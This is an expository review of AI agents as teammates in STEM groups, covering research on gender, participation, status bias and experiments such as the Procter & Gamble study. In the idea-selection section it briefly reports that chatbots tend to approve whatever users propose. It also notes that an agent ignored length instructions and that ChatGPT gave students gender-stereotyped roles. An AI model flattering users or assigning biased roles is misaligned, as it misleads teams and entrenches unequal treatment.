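# Generative AI as a teammate in collaborative STEM work: performance, participation and bias

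## Who gets heard in STEM teams, and what it means for an AI to join one

Human-AI teaming is work in which at least one person and one AI agent depend on each other to reach a shared goal. Researchers first applied the idea to robots, cockpit automation and other machines with narrow skills. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since extended it to agents that can discuss and argue about almost any subject in ordinary language. People in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) do much of their work in groups, and these agents now join student projects and professional discussions, where they propose ideas, raise objections and help make decisions.

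An AI teammate joins a group in which some members already talk more than others, and a suggestion may fare better or worse depending on who makes it. In STEM, these differences often follow gender. Most of the research on them concerns women, and there is much less evidence on race, disability or language background.

### From assistant to participant

An AI assistant answers one person, who decides when to ask, reads the answer in private and chooses what to pass on to colleagues. An AI teammate takes turns in the team's own discussion, where everyone sees its messages and it may post without being asked. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such agents with earlier classroom software, which gave students a place to work together but took no part in the work. Here "teammate" means only that the agent takes turns; whether it deserves the status of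 a member is disputed. A teammate's messages compete with those of the humans for the group's attention, whereas a private assistant can strengthen what one person says without using any of the group's time.

A language model produces text when a program sends it an input, and it keeps no record of the exchange by itself. In a group chat, the program keeps track of the conversation, assembles each input, sends it to the model and posts the answer under the agent's name. Choi and colleagues used TRAIL, a text-chat platform for research on human-AI teams, to team two undergraduates with such an agent, which ran on GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. Each team had twenty minutes to rank fifteen salvaged items by their value for survival after an emergency landing on the moon or in a cold wilderness. Other students did the same exercise in teams of three humans.

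The input begins with standing instructions. Choi and colleagues told the model to work with its teammates towards a solution, build knowledge jointly and share insights. They also gave it a persona, a stable manner to adopt, which was empathetic, friendly and ready to match the others' tone. Another designer might ask the same model to play the contrarian. Agents do not always follow their instructions. The researchers also asked for short, natural replies, but the agent still wrote nearly three times as many words per message as the students did.

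A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and long inputs are slow and expensive, so the program on TRAIL summarised earlier exchanges and sent the summary along with the current messages. Today's models can hold a whole twenty-minute chat, but a semester-long project still needs something similar. If the summary leaves out a suggestion, the agent cannot return to it or credit the person who made it.

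The program also needs a rule for when the agent speaks. With a single user, the model answers every message, but in a group most messages aren't addressed to anyone in particular. The crudest rule is to answer every human message. In a chat with two humans, the agent then writes half of all messages and each person writes a quarter on average. A designer can instead have the agent wait until someone mentions its name or until the chat has been quiet for some seconds, or have the program prompt the model after each message to decide whether it has anything worth adding. Each rule affects the humans' share of the discussion. Even an agent that waits for silence can reduce that share, because by filling every pause it takes openings that a hesitant member might have used.

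Finally, the agent needs a name. Choi and colleagues gave everyone, including the agent, a random nickname to keep gender and ethnicity from influencing the discussion. Few real teams can hide those cues, and sociologists trace much of the inequality in human groups to them.

### Why some members carry more weight

*Beyond a Neutral Tool or Teammate* (Duan, Freeman and McNeese, 2026) reports that women make up about 22% of the global AI workforce. According to its review of earlier research, when men outnumber women in a team, men often interrupt women more frequently and with more success, and the group is often more likely to ignore or override what women contribute.

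Expectation states theory describes how this can happen without anyone intending it. People who begin a joint task rarely know who among them is good at it, so they look for clues. Some clues relate directly to the task, such as experience with similar problems. Others are diffuse status characteristics, such as gender, race or age, which people take as signs of general ability because their culture values one category above another. Each member uses these clues, often without noticing, to form expectations of how useful everyone's contributions will be, including their own. Members then direct questions to the person they expect most from, give that person more time, judge their answers more kindly and give way to them sooner in a disagreement. As a result, that person says more and wins more arguments, which seems to confirm the expectations.

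*Status characteristics and social interaction* (Berger, Cohen and Zelditch, 1971), the founding paper, reported a test with Air Force sergeants. They formed low expectations of themselves when their partner was a commissioned officer and high ones when their partner was an airman, a lower rank, which suggests that a person's standing depends on who they are working with. Later experiments extended the pattern to gender and race. Both women and men expected more of men, and both Black and White participants expected more of White people.

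*Theoretical assumptions of status characteristics theory (Berger et al., 1977)*, a summary of this branch of the theory, includes two premises that bear on any attempt to change a team. The first is that people will treat a noticeable characteristic as relevant to the task unless something explicitly separates the two. Saying nothing about gender therefore does not remove its influence, although good evidence of who can do what may outweigh it. The second is that newcomers' status becomes part of the team's structure when they arrive and remains part of it after they leave. Berger and his co-workers were writing about people, so experiments are needed to test whether humans also assign a rank to software and revise their view of one another when they do.

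Philosophers treat the same events as a moral problem. Miranda Fricker used the term epistemic injustice for wrongs done to people as knowers, and her central case is a speaker whom others believe less than they should because of prejudice. If an engineer warns of a faulty load calculation and her colleagues dismiss her warning because she is a woman, she suffers this wrong even if someone else catches the fault the next day. The corresponding ideal is epistemic equity, where a team takes up ideas on their merits. Participation equity is only an even spread of speaking turns or words, so a team can achieve it and still adopt a woman's proposal only after a man has repeated it.

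Expectation states theory deals mainly with how team members rate one another, while stereotype threat is a speaker's own concern about being judged by a stereotype. A woman who suspects that others will treat her wrong answer as proof about women in engineering has a reason to keep quiet that a male teammate does not have. Researchers dispute how much this concern harms performance. In 2018, a preregistered study of about 2,000 Dutch secondary-school students by Paulette Flore and colleagues found no effect of stereotype threat on girls' mathematics scores. Stereotype threat may still affect whether people speak up, which a written test does not measure.

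The management scholar Amy Edmondson, who brought the concept of psychological safety into research on teams in 1999, defined it as a team's shared belief that members can ask questions, object or admit an error without being punished. Without that belief, everyone has reason to stay silent, especially members who expect to be judged more harshly.

### Scarce in the field, outnumbered in the room

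An underrepresented member belongs to a group that makes up a smaller share of a STEM field than of the population. A numerical minority is a person whose group is the smaller one in a particular team. The two often coincide, but in an engineering team of three women and one man, the women are underrepresented in the field while the man is the numerical minority.

Dasgupta, Scircle and Hunsinger (2015), in *Female peers in small work groups enhance women's motivation, verbal participation*, separated the two by experiment. They recruited 122 female engineering students at a university where women made up 15% of engineering students, and analysed data from 120. They randomly assigned each woman to a group of four in which she was the only woman, one of two or one of three. Only this gender mix varied. Her three teammates were research assistants following a script, though she did not know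 this. After a short introduction, she worked on engineering problems alone and reported how worried and how eager she felt about the group task. The group then worked on the problems for fifteen minutes, and the assistants rated her afterwards.

| Women in the group of four | Participants | Worry relative to eagerness | Participation rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 36 | 1.14 | 4.85 |
| Two | 41 | 0.87 | 4.74 |
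| Three | 43 | 0.83 | 5.36 |

Only the lone women had a ratio above 1, which means more worry than eagerness. The difference was fairly large among first-year students (0.74 standard deviations) and practically zero among more advanced students. Women participated more actively when they were in the majority, whatever their year, but those in evenly split groups were no more active than lone women. Among women who readily associated engineering with men in a reaction-time test, being alone was also linked to lower confidence and weaker career plans, while being in either of the other two kinds of group was not.

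Random assignment is a great strength of the experiment, but its measure of participation is indirect. The assistants rated how helpful, motivated, confident, interested and comfortable the participant had been, and nobody counted words or turns. Most raters in the female-majority groups were women, whereas lone women were rated by three men, so part of the difference may come from the raters. The statistical evidence is also modest (p = 0.039), and working with strangers for fifteen minutes is very different from working on a semester-long project.

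In *Gender-Based Performance in a Collaborative Learning Engineering Classroom*, Wang and McMahon (2025) examined the grades of 598 students in an environmental engineering course at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Groups of three to five solved weekly problem sets and handed in one solution. Women in mixed groups scored higher on these sets than women in all-female groups. Men's scores did not differ by type of group, and neither did exam results for women or men. These findings do not necessarily contradict those of Dasgupta and colleagues, because the instructor had made sure that women were never outnumbered in a mixed group, so the course had no lone women to compare. The instructor also did not assign the groups randomly, and significant differences appeared only from 2020 onwards, when the pandemic changed how students met.

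The large-scale evidence from random assignment comes from outside STEM. In *Gender and Performance in Collaboration*, Coveney, García-Gómez and Bago d'Uva (2025) followed about 3,000 economics students at a Dutch university who were randomly paired for two months at a time to write, analyse data, give feedback and present. After controlling for individual ability, mixed pairs earned grades 0.15 standard deviations higher than all-male pairs, and all-female pairs earned grades 0.17 higher. But in a survey of one year's students, mixed pairs reported a worse atmosphere and less motivation than all-male pairs, and women with a male partner described him as less motivated and said they had to monitor the work more. These gaps were small, with average atmosphere ratings close to 4 out of 5 for every type of pair, but a team can still earn a good grade when its members share the work unevenly.

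Outnumbered women do not always receive less credit. Wang and Ranjbar (2026), in *Investigating Gender Bias in Peer Evaluation within First-Year Engineering Teams*, analysed how 2,963 engineering students divided a fixed pool of points among their teammates, where 25 points stood for an equal contribution. In teams with a male majority, women received nearly 28 points and men just under 25 in both years studied, though the gap was statistically significant only in the second. Ratings of the same students' behaviour hardly differed by gender. Wang and Ranjbar interpret the gap as a premium for being in the minority, but it could equally be a reward for extra work, since the women in the Dutch study reported longer hours than the men. The gap is also based on only 18 women in the first year and 48 in the second. Points awarded at the end of a semester are weak evidence of whose ideas the team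 adopted during it, so the result fits poorly with expectation states theory but does not refute it.

### Does a balanced discussion make a better team?

The best-known evidence that it does comes from Woolley and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the statistical factor that summarises this tendency general intelligence. Woolley's team tested whether groups have a similar factor. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. Across the 192 groups, who were split between two studies, one factor accounted for 43% of the variation in groups' scores in the first study and 44% in the second. In the first study, it also predicted how well a group later played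 checkers against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

Members' individual intelligence was only weakly correlated with this collective factor. Groups scored higher when their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of 0.26) and when they included more women (0.23), the latter largely because women scored higher on the eyes test. Turn-taking was the most strongly correlated. Among groups whose members wore badges that recorded speech, those that shared turns less evenly scored lower (−0.41). The researchers did not make any group share its turns, though, so capable groups may simply find sharing easier.

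Other teams have had trouble reproducing the result. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, pooled eight independent samples and found a correlation of 0.26 between the collective factor and performance on a further task, half the figure from Woolley's first study. When Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, tested 29 student groups, two factors fitted the scores better than one, and neither turn-taking nor the share of women was significantly linked to them. However, a sample that small could easily miss a moderate correlation. Woolley's team has combined 22 of its own studies, with 1,356 groups, and again found the single factor, but Rowe and colleagues point out that the analysis left out other researchers' work, most of which conflicts with this finding.

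The strongest challenge to equal turn-taking comes from well-structured tasks. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, gave pairs reasoning problems that had one correct answer. Individual intelligence and confidence best predicted a pair's score, social sensitivity helped somewhat, and equal turn-taking did not matter. Pairs that did better together than their members had done alone shared turns less evenly than the weakest pairs, perhaps because the more able partner took the lead. Pairs are a special case because neither member can be outvoted, but the result is enough to show that equal turn-taking does not help every team.

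Many experiments with AI teammates use text chat, which raises a further doubt about collective intelligence. LSE's *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* describes a study of online groups in which no single factor for collective intelligence emerged, whatever combination of tasks the researchers tried. But *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, a 2014 study, found that skill at inferring what other people think and feel predicted collective intelligence equally well online and face to face.

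The performance argument for balanced participation is therefore conditional. A team gains when the member who knows something relevant can get it across, and an equal number of turns is at best a rough sign of that. On a puzzle with a checkable answer, a low-status member can prove that she is right. In much design and research work, no such proof is available when the team must decide, so a team that defers to status may follow the wrong person without finding out. The justice argument holds regardless of performance, because disbelieving someone out of prejudice wrongs her even when the project turns out well.

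People who study or build AI teammates hold four views on adding an agent to a STEM team. The most optimistic is that an AI member makes the team more capable by adding knowledge, ideas and objections that the humans would have missed. Some researchers also hope for fairer discussion, arguing that a well-designed agent can help underrepresented members take part, for instance by inviting a quiet person to speak or returning to an idea the group passed over. Others expect the agent to bring existing bias into the team, because it learned its language from people who hold the expectations that silence some members. A fourth group maintains that people should use AI as a tool and not treat it as a team member.

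## The case that an AI member makes teams more capable

A colleague can improve the work, contribute knowledge others lack and make a difficult task more enjoyable. Those most optimistic about AI teammates argue that generative AI now does much of this too. A language model can propose and criticise ideas, explain an unfamiliar field in plain words and reply with patience and encouragement, at any hour and at little cost.

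This argument can be tested by comparing individuals and pairs, with and without AI. If AI provides what a colleague provides, one person with AI should do about as well as two people without it, and a pair with AI should do better still.

### A field experiment at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, *Organization Science*, June 2026) reports this comparison at Procter & Gamble, a multinational consumer goods company. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees in research and development (R&D) or commercial roles took part in one-day online workshops, and 776 completed all the surveys. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair combined an R&D specialist with a commercial one, as the company's early product teams usually do.

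Each business unit set a real problem. One unit asked how to motivate consumers who had never tried a type of product to use it routinely. Participants wrote down five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal, including the work and resources it would need. Those with AI had an hour of training in prompting, then used a chat tool built on GPT-4. Pairs worked over a video call, and one randomly chosen member shared a screen and submitted the proposal. The organisers promised to present the best proposals to the heads of the business units, so participants had a professional reason to try hard.

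Evaluators then scored the quality of each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or whether AI had helped. They were 22 business and engineering students or recent graduates, according to the working paper of the same title (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025). Each proposal received about three ratings. These agreed only weakly (correlation of about 0.2), though averaging them removes some of the noise.

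In the table, quality and positive emotions are in standard deviations, relative to people who worked alone without AI.

| Condition | Proposals | Quality | Share in the top tenth | Positive emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% | 0 |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% | +0.27 |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% | +0.46 |
| Pair with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% | +0.64 |

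People working alone with AI did at least as well as pairs without it. They scored 0.37 standard deviations, or about 10%, higher than people without AI. For a single employee on this kind of task, the AI helped roughly as much as a human partner from another department.

The evidence that AI improved the pairs is weaker. Pairs with AI scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it, a gap that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.24). They also produced the largest share of top proposals, but their lead over pairs without AI was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore found clear augmentation (humans with AI outperforming humans alone) only for individuals. It could not test for synergy (the combination also outperforming the AI alone) because the AI never worked by itself.

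Dell'Acqua and colleagues use the two gaps to estimate how much of a colleague's role the AI took over. If the AI had only helped with tasks people do by themselves, such as drafting, it should have helped pairs as much as individuals. It added 0.37 for individuals and only 0.15 for pairs, so they attribute roughly 40% of the individual gain to such help and 60% to functions a human partner normally performs. They call the split indicative, and it is very imprecise because the true gain for pairs could plausibly be zero or as large as the gain for individuals.

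Longer, more polished writing might also have impressed the evaluators. Proposals written with AI were around 900 words long, compared with 380 for the others. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports that longer proposals did not score higher among participants without AI, but few of those would have been as long as the AI-assisted ones. Stronger evidence against this explanation is that the AI group's five initial ideas were already of higher quality before anyone expanded them.

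### Better ideas, but not better choices

The five-idea stage also measured the quality of participants' ideas separately from their ability to recognise the best one. AI raised the average quality of the ideas and left the spread between the best and the worst about the same. Pairs without AI chose their own best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for participants with AI and 20% for picking at random. The ideas that AI users chose were still better on average, because they had a stronger set to choose from.

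Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that chatbots tend to approve of whatever users propose, while a human partner is more likely to object. People may also understand an idea less well when they did not work it out themselves. Participants may not have asked the AI to help them choose, in which case the result is weak evidence about its judgement. In any case, the experiment gives no reason to expect that AI would help a team that already has plenty of ideas but struggles to pick one.

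The claim about expertise depends on a different rating, in which evaluators placed each proposal on a seven-point scale from commercial to technical. R&D staff working alone without AI leaned towards technical proposals and commercial staff towards commercial ones, but this difference largely disappeared when they used AI. Pairs without AI tended to produce proposals of one type or the other, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues take as a sign that the more influential partner had prevailed. Pairs with AI more often produced a mixture, so the AI may have reduced one person's dominance.

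The data do not fully support that interpretation. It relies on finished proposals, which do not show who prevailed in the conversation. AI-assisted proposals were also more similar to one another in meaning, so the gap between the professions may have narrowed because everyone drew on the same source. A balanced proposal is not necessarily technically sound, and evaluators' feasibility ratings did not differ significantly between conditions. The AI helped specialists cover the other department's concerns, but the experiment does not establish that they could solve that department's problems.

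Participants rated their enthusiasm, energy and excitement before and after the task, along with their anxiety, frustration and distress. Positive feelings rose more with AI than without it, and rose most in pairs with AI. Negative feelings fell by about 0.23 standard deviations relative to people working alone without AI. These are reactions to a single day with a new tool. Employees had also signed up partly to learn about generative AI, so those who began without it may have felt let down. Enthusiasm is also different from psychological safety, because someone can enjoy working with a chatbot and still be afraid to contradict her manager.

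The published article reports the same main quality results as the 2025 working paper, but it adds an analysis of how people chose among their ideas and omits the results on time. In the working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported that individuals with AI spent 16.4% less time on the task than individuals without it, and pairs with AI spent 12.7% less. Their regression, which gives less weight to very slow participants, implies larger savings of about 31% and 27%. It also implies that a typical person without AI spent only about 25 minutes on the proposal, a small part of the day-long workshop. The published article more cautiously describes AI's potential to improve access to expertise, rather than to "democratize expertise". It also moves the finding that AI-assisted proposals resemble one another from a figure to an endnote.

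Four of the co-authors worked for Procter & Gamble, which also gave money to the Harvard institute that some of the others belonged to. Random assignment, blind scoring and a plan registered in advance limit how far these ties could have biased the main result. The size of the gain is probably out of date, since today's models are far more capable than GPT-4 and many more people know how to use them.

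### When each member holds part of the answer

Teams also have to combine facts that different members hold. Psychologists study this with the hidden profile task, in which each member's own information favours a wrong option and the team can identify the right one only by pooling what its members know. Suppose three engineers must choose between two pumps, and every strength or weakness counts equally.

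| | Pump A | Pump B |
|---|---|---|
| Known to all three | 2 strengths | 1 weakness |
| Known only to one engineer (different for each) | 1 weakness | 1 strength |
| What each engineer sees | 2 strengths, 1 weakness | 1 strength, 1 weakness |
| What the team knows together | 2 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 1 weakness |

Each engineer arrives with a reasonable preference for pump A. Pump B is better, but they will find this out only if each shares what the others don't know.

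Human teams often fail to do so. The engineers agree from the start, so they have little reason to keep talking, and even groups that disagree often compare preferences and follow the majority before they have shared the facts. A fact that all three engineers know is also more likely to come up than one that only one of them knows, because any of the three could mention it. When someone does mention a private fact, nobody else can confirm it, so it seems less reliable. Expectation states theory suggests that the others may also discount the decisive fact if the engineer who shares it has low status.

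Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, gave such a task to 215 students in 81 teams. The students acted as an airline's selection committee, meeting face to face for up to half an hour to choose one of four candidates for a pilot's job. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. Some teams consisted of three students. Others included "Alex", a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, which the researchers introduced as part of the team. In one version, Alex had all forty facts about the candidates. In the other, it replaced the third student and had only that student's share of them.

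Only 28% of the human teams chose the right candidate, about the same as guessing. Of the teams with a fully informed Alex, 68% did. These teams also mentioned 79% of the facts that only one member had received, compared with 39% in the human teams, and were more willing to abandon their initial choices. With a partly informed Alex, the success rate was 29%, no better than without AI.

The improvement is large, but the researchers had given the fully informed Alex every fact and told it how to weigh them, an advantage no human member had. They had also adjusted its instructions until it recommended a candidate as intended. The students mainly had to ask it and believe the answer. A printed list of the forty facts might have worked as well, but no team received one. In a real project, important facts are often scattered because nobody has written them down, and an AI cannot supply facts it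 has not been given.

The partly informed Alex was in the same position as an ordinary colleague and recommended a wrong candidate, as a person with the same facts probably would have. Students questioned it more and trusted it less than the fully informed version, and followed its recommendation in only 41% of teams, compared with 79%. Scepticism alone was not enough to find the right candidate. In all eight of these teams that chose correctly, at least one student had favoured that candidate before the discussion began. The comparison is imperfect because these teams had two humans rather than three, but it counts against the idea that adding one well-read member is enough.

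An AI without the relevant facts can still help a team by getting the humans to share theirs. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested this with 138 online groups of three, who had to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. The AI, which ran on GPT-5, had no information about the candidates. After new messages, it assessed whether the group would benefit from a summary, a prompt to a quiet member or an argument for another option, and it intervened only when the expected benefit was high. The right candidate was the unanimous choice in 57% of groups with the AI and 33% of groups without it.

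Part of that gain may reflect more agreement rather than better judgement, because a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right person, and groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. But when the AI addressed the whole group, members also revealed more of their private facts about the best candidate (2.3 on average, compared with 1.7), although the AI did not make their shares of the discussion more equal. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) documents that groups composed only of AI agents also have trouble with these tasks.

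### Who would gain most from cheap expertise?

The performance argument leads to an argument about equity. In STEM, people get much of their practical knowledge from people they know. A junior engineer with a senior friend can ask which test results to distrust or how to get a budget approved. One without such contacts must work it out slowly or ask in front of the whole team, where a naive question may confirm what others already suspect about her. An AI can answer the same question privately. If it supplies expertise that people used to get through connections, those with the fewest connections should gain most, and they may often include underrepresented members.

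The closest evidence is a comparison of Procter & Gamble employees who regularly developed new products with those who seldom did. The less experienced employees, working alone with AI, performed about as well as pairs without AI that included at least one experienced person. Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that AI can substitute for guidance from someone who knows the task.

AI improved the scores of both less experienced and experienced people, which is valuable, but the same data do not show that it narrowed a gap between them. Among people working alone without AI, the two groups had almost identical scores. AI raised the less experienced group's scores by 0.32 standard deviations and the experienced group's by 0.43. The difference between those gains is well within the margin of error, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if newcomers benefited most.

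Neither this experiment nor that of Zercher and colleagues tested whether the effect of AI depended on gender, race or seniority. More than half of the Procter & Gamble participants were women, and the researchers adjusted some estimates for gender, job level and years at the company, but these adjustments do not show whether women or junior staff gained more or less than others. The researchers also left the most senior employees out of the random assignment. In Zercher's experiment, all participants were students and about 65% were men, and the researchers said they had not focused on team diversity. Neither article reports results by race.

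Blind scoring is a strength of the Procter & Gamble experiment, but it further limits the experiment's support for the equity argument. The evaluators did not know who had written each proposal, so they judged a junior woman's work on its merits. In a real team, her colleagues know which ideas are hers and may discount them because they expect less of her. AI does not remove those low expectations, and colleagues who know she used it may also give the software the credit. Better access to expertise therefore does not guarantee epistemic equity.

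### A shared tool or a member?

Even if all these results hold, a sceptic could object that they are not about AI teammates. The pairs at Procter & Gamble talked to each other on a call and typed questions into a chat window. The AI did not follow their conversation and answered only when prompted. In the sense used here, it was an assistant that two people shared. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call it a teammate because it reproduced some of the benefits of having one, not because of how it took part.

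Zercher and colleagues went further by naming the chatbot Alex and giving it a place in the team, but on a five-point scale their students rated it 4.2 as a tool and 2.4 as a team member. Even so, once the team began using Alex, the student in front of the laptop mentioned more facts than the others, because that student read its answers aloud. A shared tool can therefore give extra influence to whoever controls it.

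A company that wants better proposals has little reason to care whether the software that improves them counts as a team member. But a private assistant might do just as well, which weakens the case for putting an AI into the team's discussion. Córdova and colleagues compared groups in which the AI posted its messages to everyone with groups in which each person had a private AI. With both arrangements, 26 of 46 groups reached the right answer, though participants rated the shared AI as more usable.

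## The case that AI can help underrepresented members take part

Better access to expertise does little for an engineer whose colleagues talk over her, so some researchers want AI to detect who goes unheard in a discussion and make room for them. *Catalyzing Equity in STEM Teams* (Nixon, Lin and Snow, 2024) was the first sustained argument for this approach in STEM teams. It is a policy proposal and contains no experiment.

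### A proposal built on team talk

Nixon and colleagues begin with what it is like to be one of very few people of your background or gender in a class or team. Male colleagues may leave women in STEM out of professional conversations, tell sexist jokes or call every engineer "he", leading the women to conclude that they are outsiders. Black, Latino and Native American students face stereotype threat about their intelligence. Nixon and colleagues argue that these pressures erode confidence and belonging, discourage people from taking part and eventually drive some out of the field. They treat stereotype threat as well established, although the large Dutch study of school mathematics found no sign of it in girls' scores.

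Teachers often assess teamwork by having students rate one another, but prejudice can distort the ratings. Nixon and colleagues cite a study in which male biology students underestimated how well their female classmates were doing. Nixon and colleagues prefer to analyse what students say to each other. Group Communication Analysis (GCA) does this by using the meaning and timing of messages to score each speaker. Its measures include responsivity (how far a person responds to others), social impact (how far others respond to that person) and internal cohesion (how far a person builds on their own earlier points).

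In an earlier study of student groups, members of the same team found that women scored higher than men on all three measures, and that men's talk became more like women's when a group contained more women. Nixon and colleagues call this an empowering message for women entering male-dominated fields. The finding also complicates their plan, because an agent designed on the assumption that women need help to be heard would have been wrong for these groups. A high social impact score also doesn't show that the others adopted a woman's ideas, because people may reply to an idea to dismiss it.

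Once software can detect such patterns, an agent could respond to them. Existing tutoring systems mostly track what a student knows, and Nixon and colleagues want agents that also respond to how team members feel and treat one another. An agent might support a member whom the others ignore, or serve as a role model by simulating a scientist from an underrepresented group. In training exercises, it could play a teammate who includes or excludes others, so that students can practise responding. The paper does not explain how an agent would choose among these options.

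The paper makes four policy recommendations. Colleges should formally assess collaborative skills by combining students' ratings, teachers' observations and AI analysis, so that each method partly makes up for the weaknesses of the others. Researchers should involve teachers and students in designing analytics that can distinguish, for example, the experience of Black women from that of women in general. Funders should support research on the social and emotional side of teamwork. Finally, policymakers should promote AI teammates designed for inclusion and train STEM professionals to work with them. The paper asserts that such teammates can reduce bias and support equal participation, but it cites no experiment showing that they have done so.

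Nixon's student Jaeyoon Choi has since found that ChatGPT assigned assertive leadership roles to male students and supportive ones to women, Nixon told Brookman-Byrne in *The cognitive psychologist reimagining STEM learning*. Nixon's open questions now include whether an AI can recognise subtle social cues and how to keep it from becoming a form of surveillance. She also hopes for systems that "listen more than they talk", unlike the long-winded agent in the moon and wilderness exercises.

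### What people in male-dominated teams want from AI

Duan and colleagues interviewed 30 AI professionals (22 women, seven men and one non-binary person) who might have to work with such agents. The interviews lasted about an hour each, and priority went to people who regularly worked in teams where men outnumbered women.

Almost all the women said they were frequently interrupted. Many also held back in meetings because they feared judgement or weighed every sentence, and some blamed their own personality for it. The men instead described a loud, fast and assertive style of discussion that left little room for quieter people. One man recalled a developer who suggested changing a model's input. Her team dismissed the idea, then discussed it seriously when a male engineer raised something similar ten minutes later. Another man said nobody listened to a tester's urgent safety concern until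 she raised it with someone privately. Experiences like these can lead women to stop raising points in meetings, which further reduces their influence on the team's decisions.

Some problems occurred outside meetings. Colleagues responded more slowly to women's politely worded requests. A senior collaborator asked one woman where the male students were, even though she had built the entire project. Another woman left her job because her employer gave men training that it denied her.

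The interviewees wanted AI to coach individuals for difficult meetings, mentor them by showing concrete evidence of their progress, and make their messages sound more direct. For teams, they suggested that it analyse meetings, manage speaking turns and make soft voices louder on video calls. Some wanted a female-coded agent, so that the only woman in a team would feel less alone. For organisations, they suggested AI training for people whom managers had passed over and regular debriefs about how evenly a team communicates.

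They also worried that a nurturing female-coded agent could reinforce the belief that women belong in supporting roles, while an assertive one could provoke the hostility that assertive women already face. One researcher had heard men make sexist jokes about a female-coded agent during her experiment. Others feared software that would grade everyone's language, and one pointed out that automated moderation on social media often harms the minorities it should protect. The men generally accepted monitoring if everyone consented, the purpose was clear and managers could not use the results to rank or punish people.

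Duan and colleagues are especially wary of leaving women to fix the problem. If a tool rewrites a woman's messages until they sound like a man's, she does extra work without changing her colleagues' prejudices. They recommend tools that present inclusion as a goal for the whole team and help men adjust their own behaviour. Some interviewees doubted that even this would work. One woman argued that an alarm would not change people who discriminate, and one man said that men were simply more authoritative in technical discussions.

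The interviews are good evidence of what these people experienced and what they would resist, but they don't show that any remedy works. Hardly anyone had used the tools they described, and Duan and colleagues call the ideas speculative. The interviewers also asked how AI might or might not address each problem, so participants were less likely to suggest other remedies, such as a better human chair. The contrast between women's and men's accounts may partly reflect where they worked, since 16 of the 22 women were in academic research and all seven men were in industry.

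### What an agent would have to detect

Private coaching is the least technically demanding option. Before a meeting, an agent needs only the agenda and the user's description of her worries. It can then play a sceptical client or suggest questions to ask, and one interviewee already used ChatGPT in this way. Coaching during a meeting is harder because the agent must detect that she has been silent and has something to add to the current topic. One man imagined smart glasses that would whisper a cue at that moment. A badly timed cue would distract her, and frequent cues could convince her that she was failing. Even good advice to speak more directly can backfire if colleagues punish women for directness they reward in men.

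An agent that invites a quiet member to speak can easily tell who is quiet, but it must also find out why, which is harder. Someone may be silent because others keep interrupting, or because she agrees, is still thinking or knows nothing about the subject. The facilitator in *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), a system for group ethics lessons, keeps a queue of people who want to speak and picks someone when nobody volunteers. Being picked may help a person who was waiting for an opening, but it may also put pressure on the only woman in the room when she fears that a wrong answer will count against all women. Asking everyone in turn avoids singling her out but takes longer.

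Crediting an idea to its originator comes closest to epistemic equity, because it concerns whose ideas count rather than who talks. The agent must recognise the same idea in different words, identify who said it first and judge whether the later speaker added anything. It could then name the first speaker when the idea returns, or record her name in the summary. In a spoken meeting, misidentifying a voice could credit the wrong person. Even an accurate record can offend, because a man who reached the idea independently may feel accused of stealing it. Crediting only the first mention would also undervalue whoever turned a vague suggestion into a workable design. If the team never returns to a good idea, the agent has no repetition to flag.

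Software that flags interruptions must do more than detect two people speaking at once, because people also overlap when they agree or help a colleague find a word. One interviewee suggested measuring how often each person gets to finish a sentence, and whether hesitant wording makes interruptions more likely. The second measure could easily lead to advice that women should speak differently. Flagging interruptions can't be tested in text chat, because nobody can cut off a message that someone has already sent.

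The interviewees disagreed about when an agent should step in. Pausing the meeting could embarrass both the person who interrupted and the person the agent was meant to help. Several men therefore preferred a summary afterwards, but one woman objected that by then her colleagues would already see her as someone without opinions. As a compromise, Duan and colleagues propose that the agent first message the interrupter or the chair privately, and discreetly alert the whole group only if the problem continues. The team would agree on these steps in advance.

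### Showing a team its own balance

The remaining mechanism, a display of how much each person talks, is much older than language models and requires only microphones and a way of telling speakers apart. In 2004, DiMicco, Pandolfo and Bender tested one in *Influencing Group Participation with a Shared Display*, with groups of four choosing a student to admit and a site for a shop. Every group did the first task without a display, and for the second, some groups saw a bar chart on the wall of each person's share of the talking, labelled from "under" to "over". The table tracks the people who talked unusually much or little in the first task. An equal share would be 25%.

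| Members | Number | Share of talk, first task | Share of talk, second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative, with display | 5 | 40.9% | 26.4% |
| Talkative, no display | 8 | 36.0% | 28.6% |
| Quiet, with display | 5 | 11.5% | 12.3% |
| Quiet, no display | 8 | 12.9% | 21.4% |

Talkative members cut back in both conditions, but about twice as much when they could see the chart. Quiet members who saw the chart hardly changed how much they spoke, while those who didn't see it spoke much more in the second task. Nearly all the time the talkative members gave up went to moderately talkative members.

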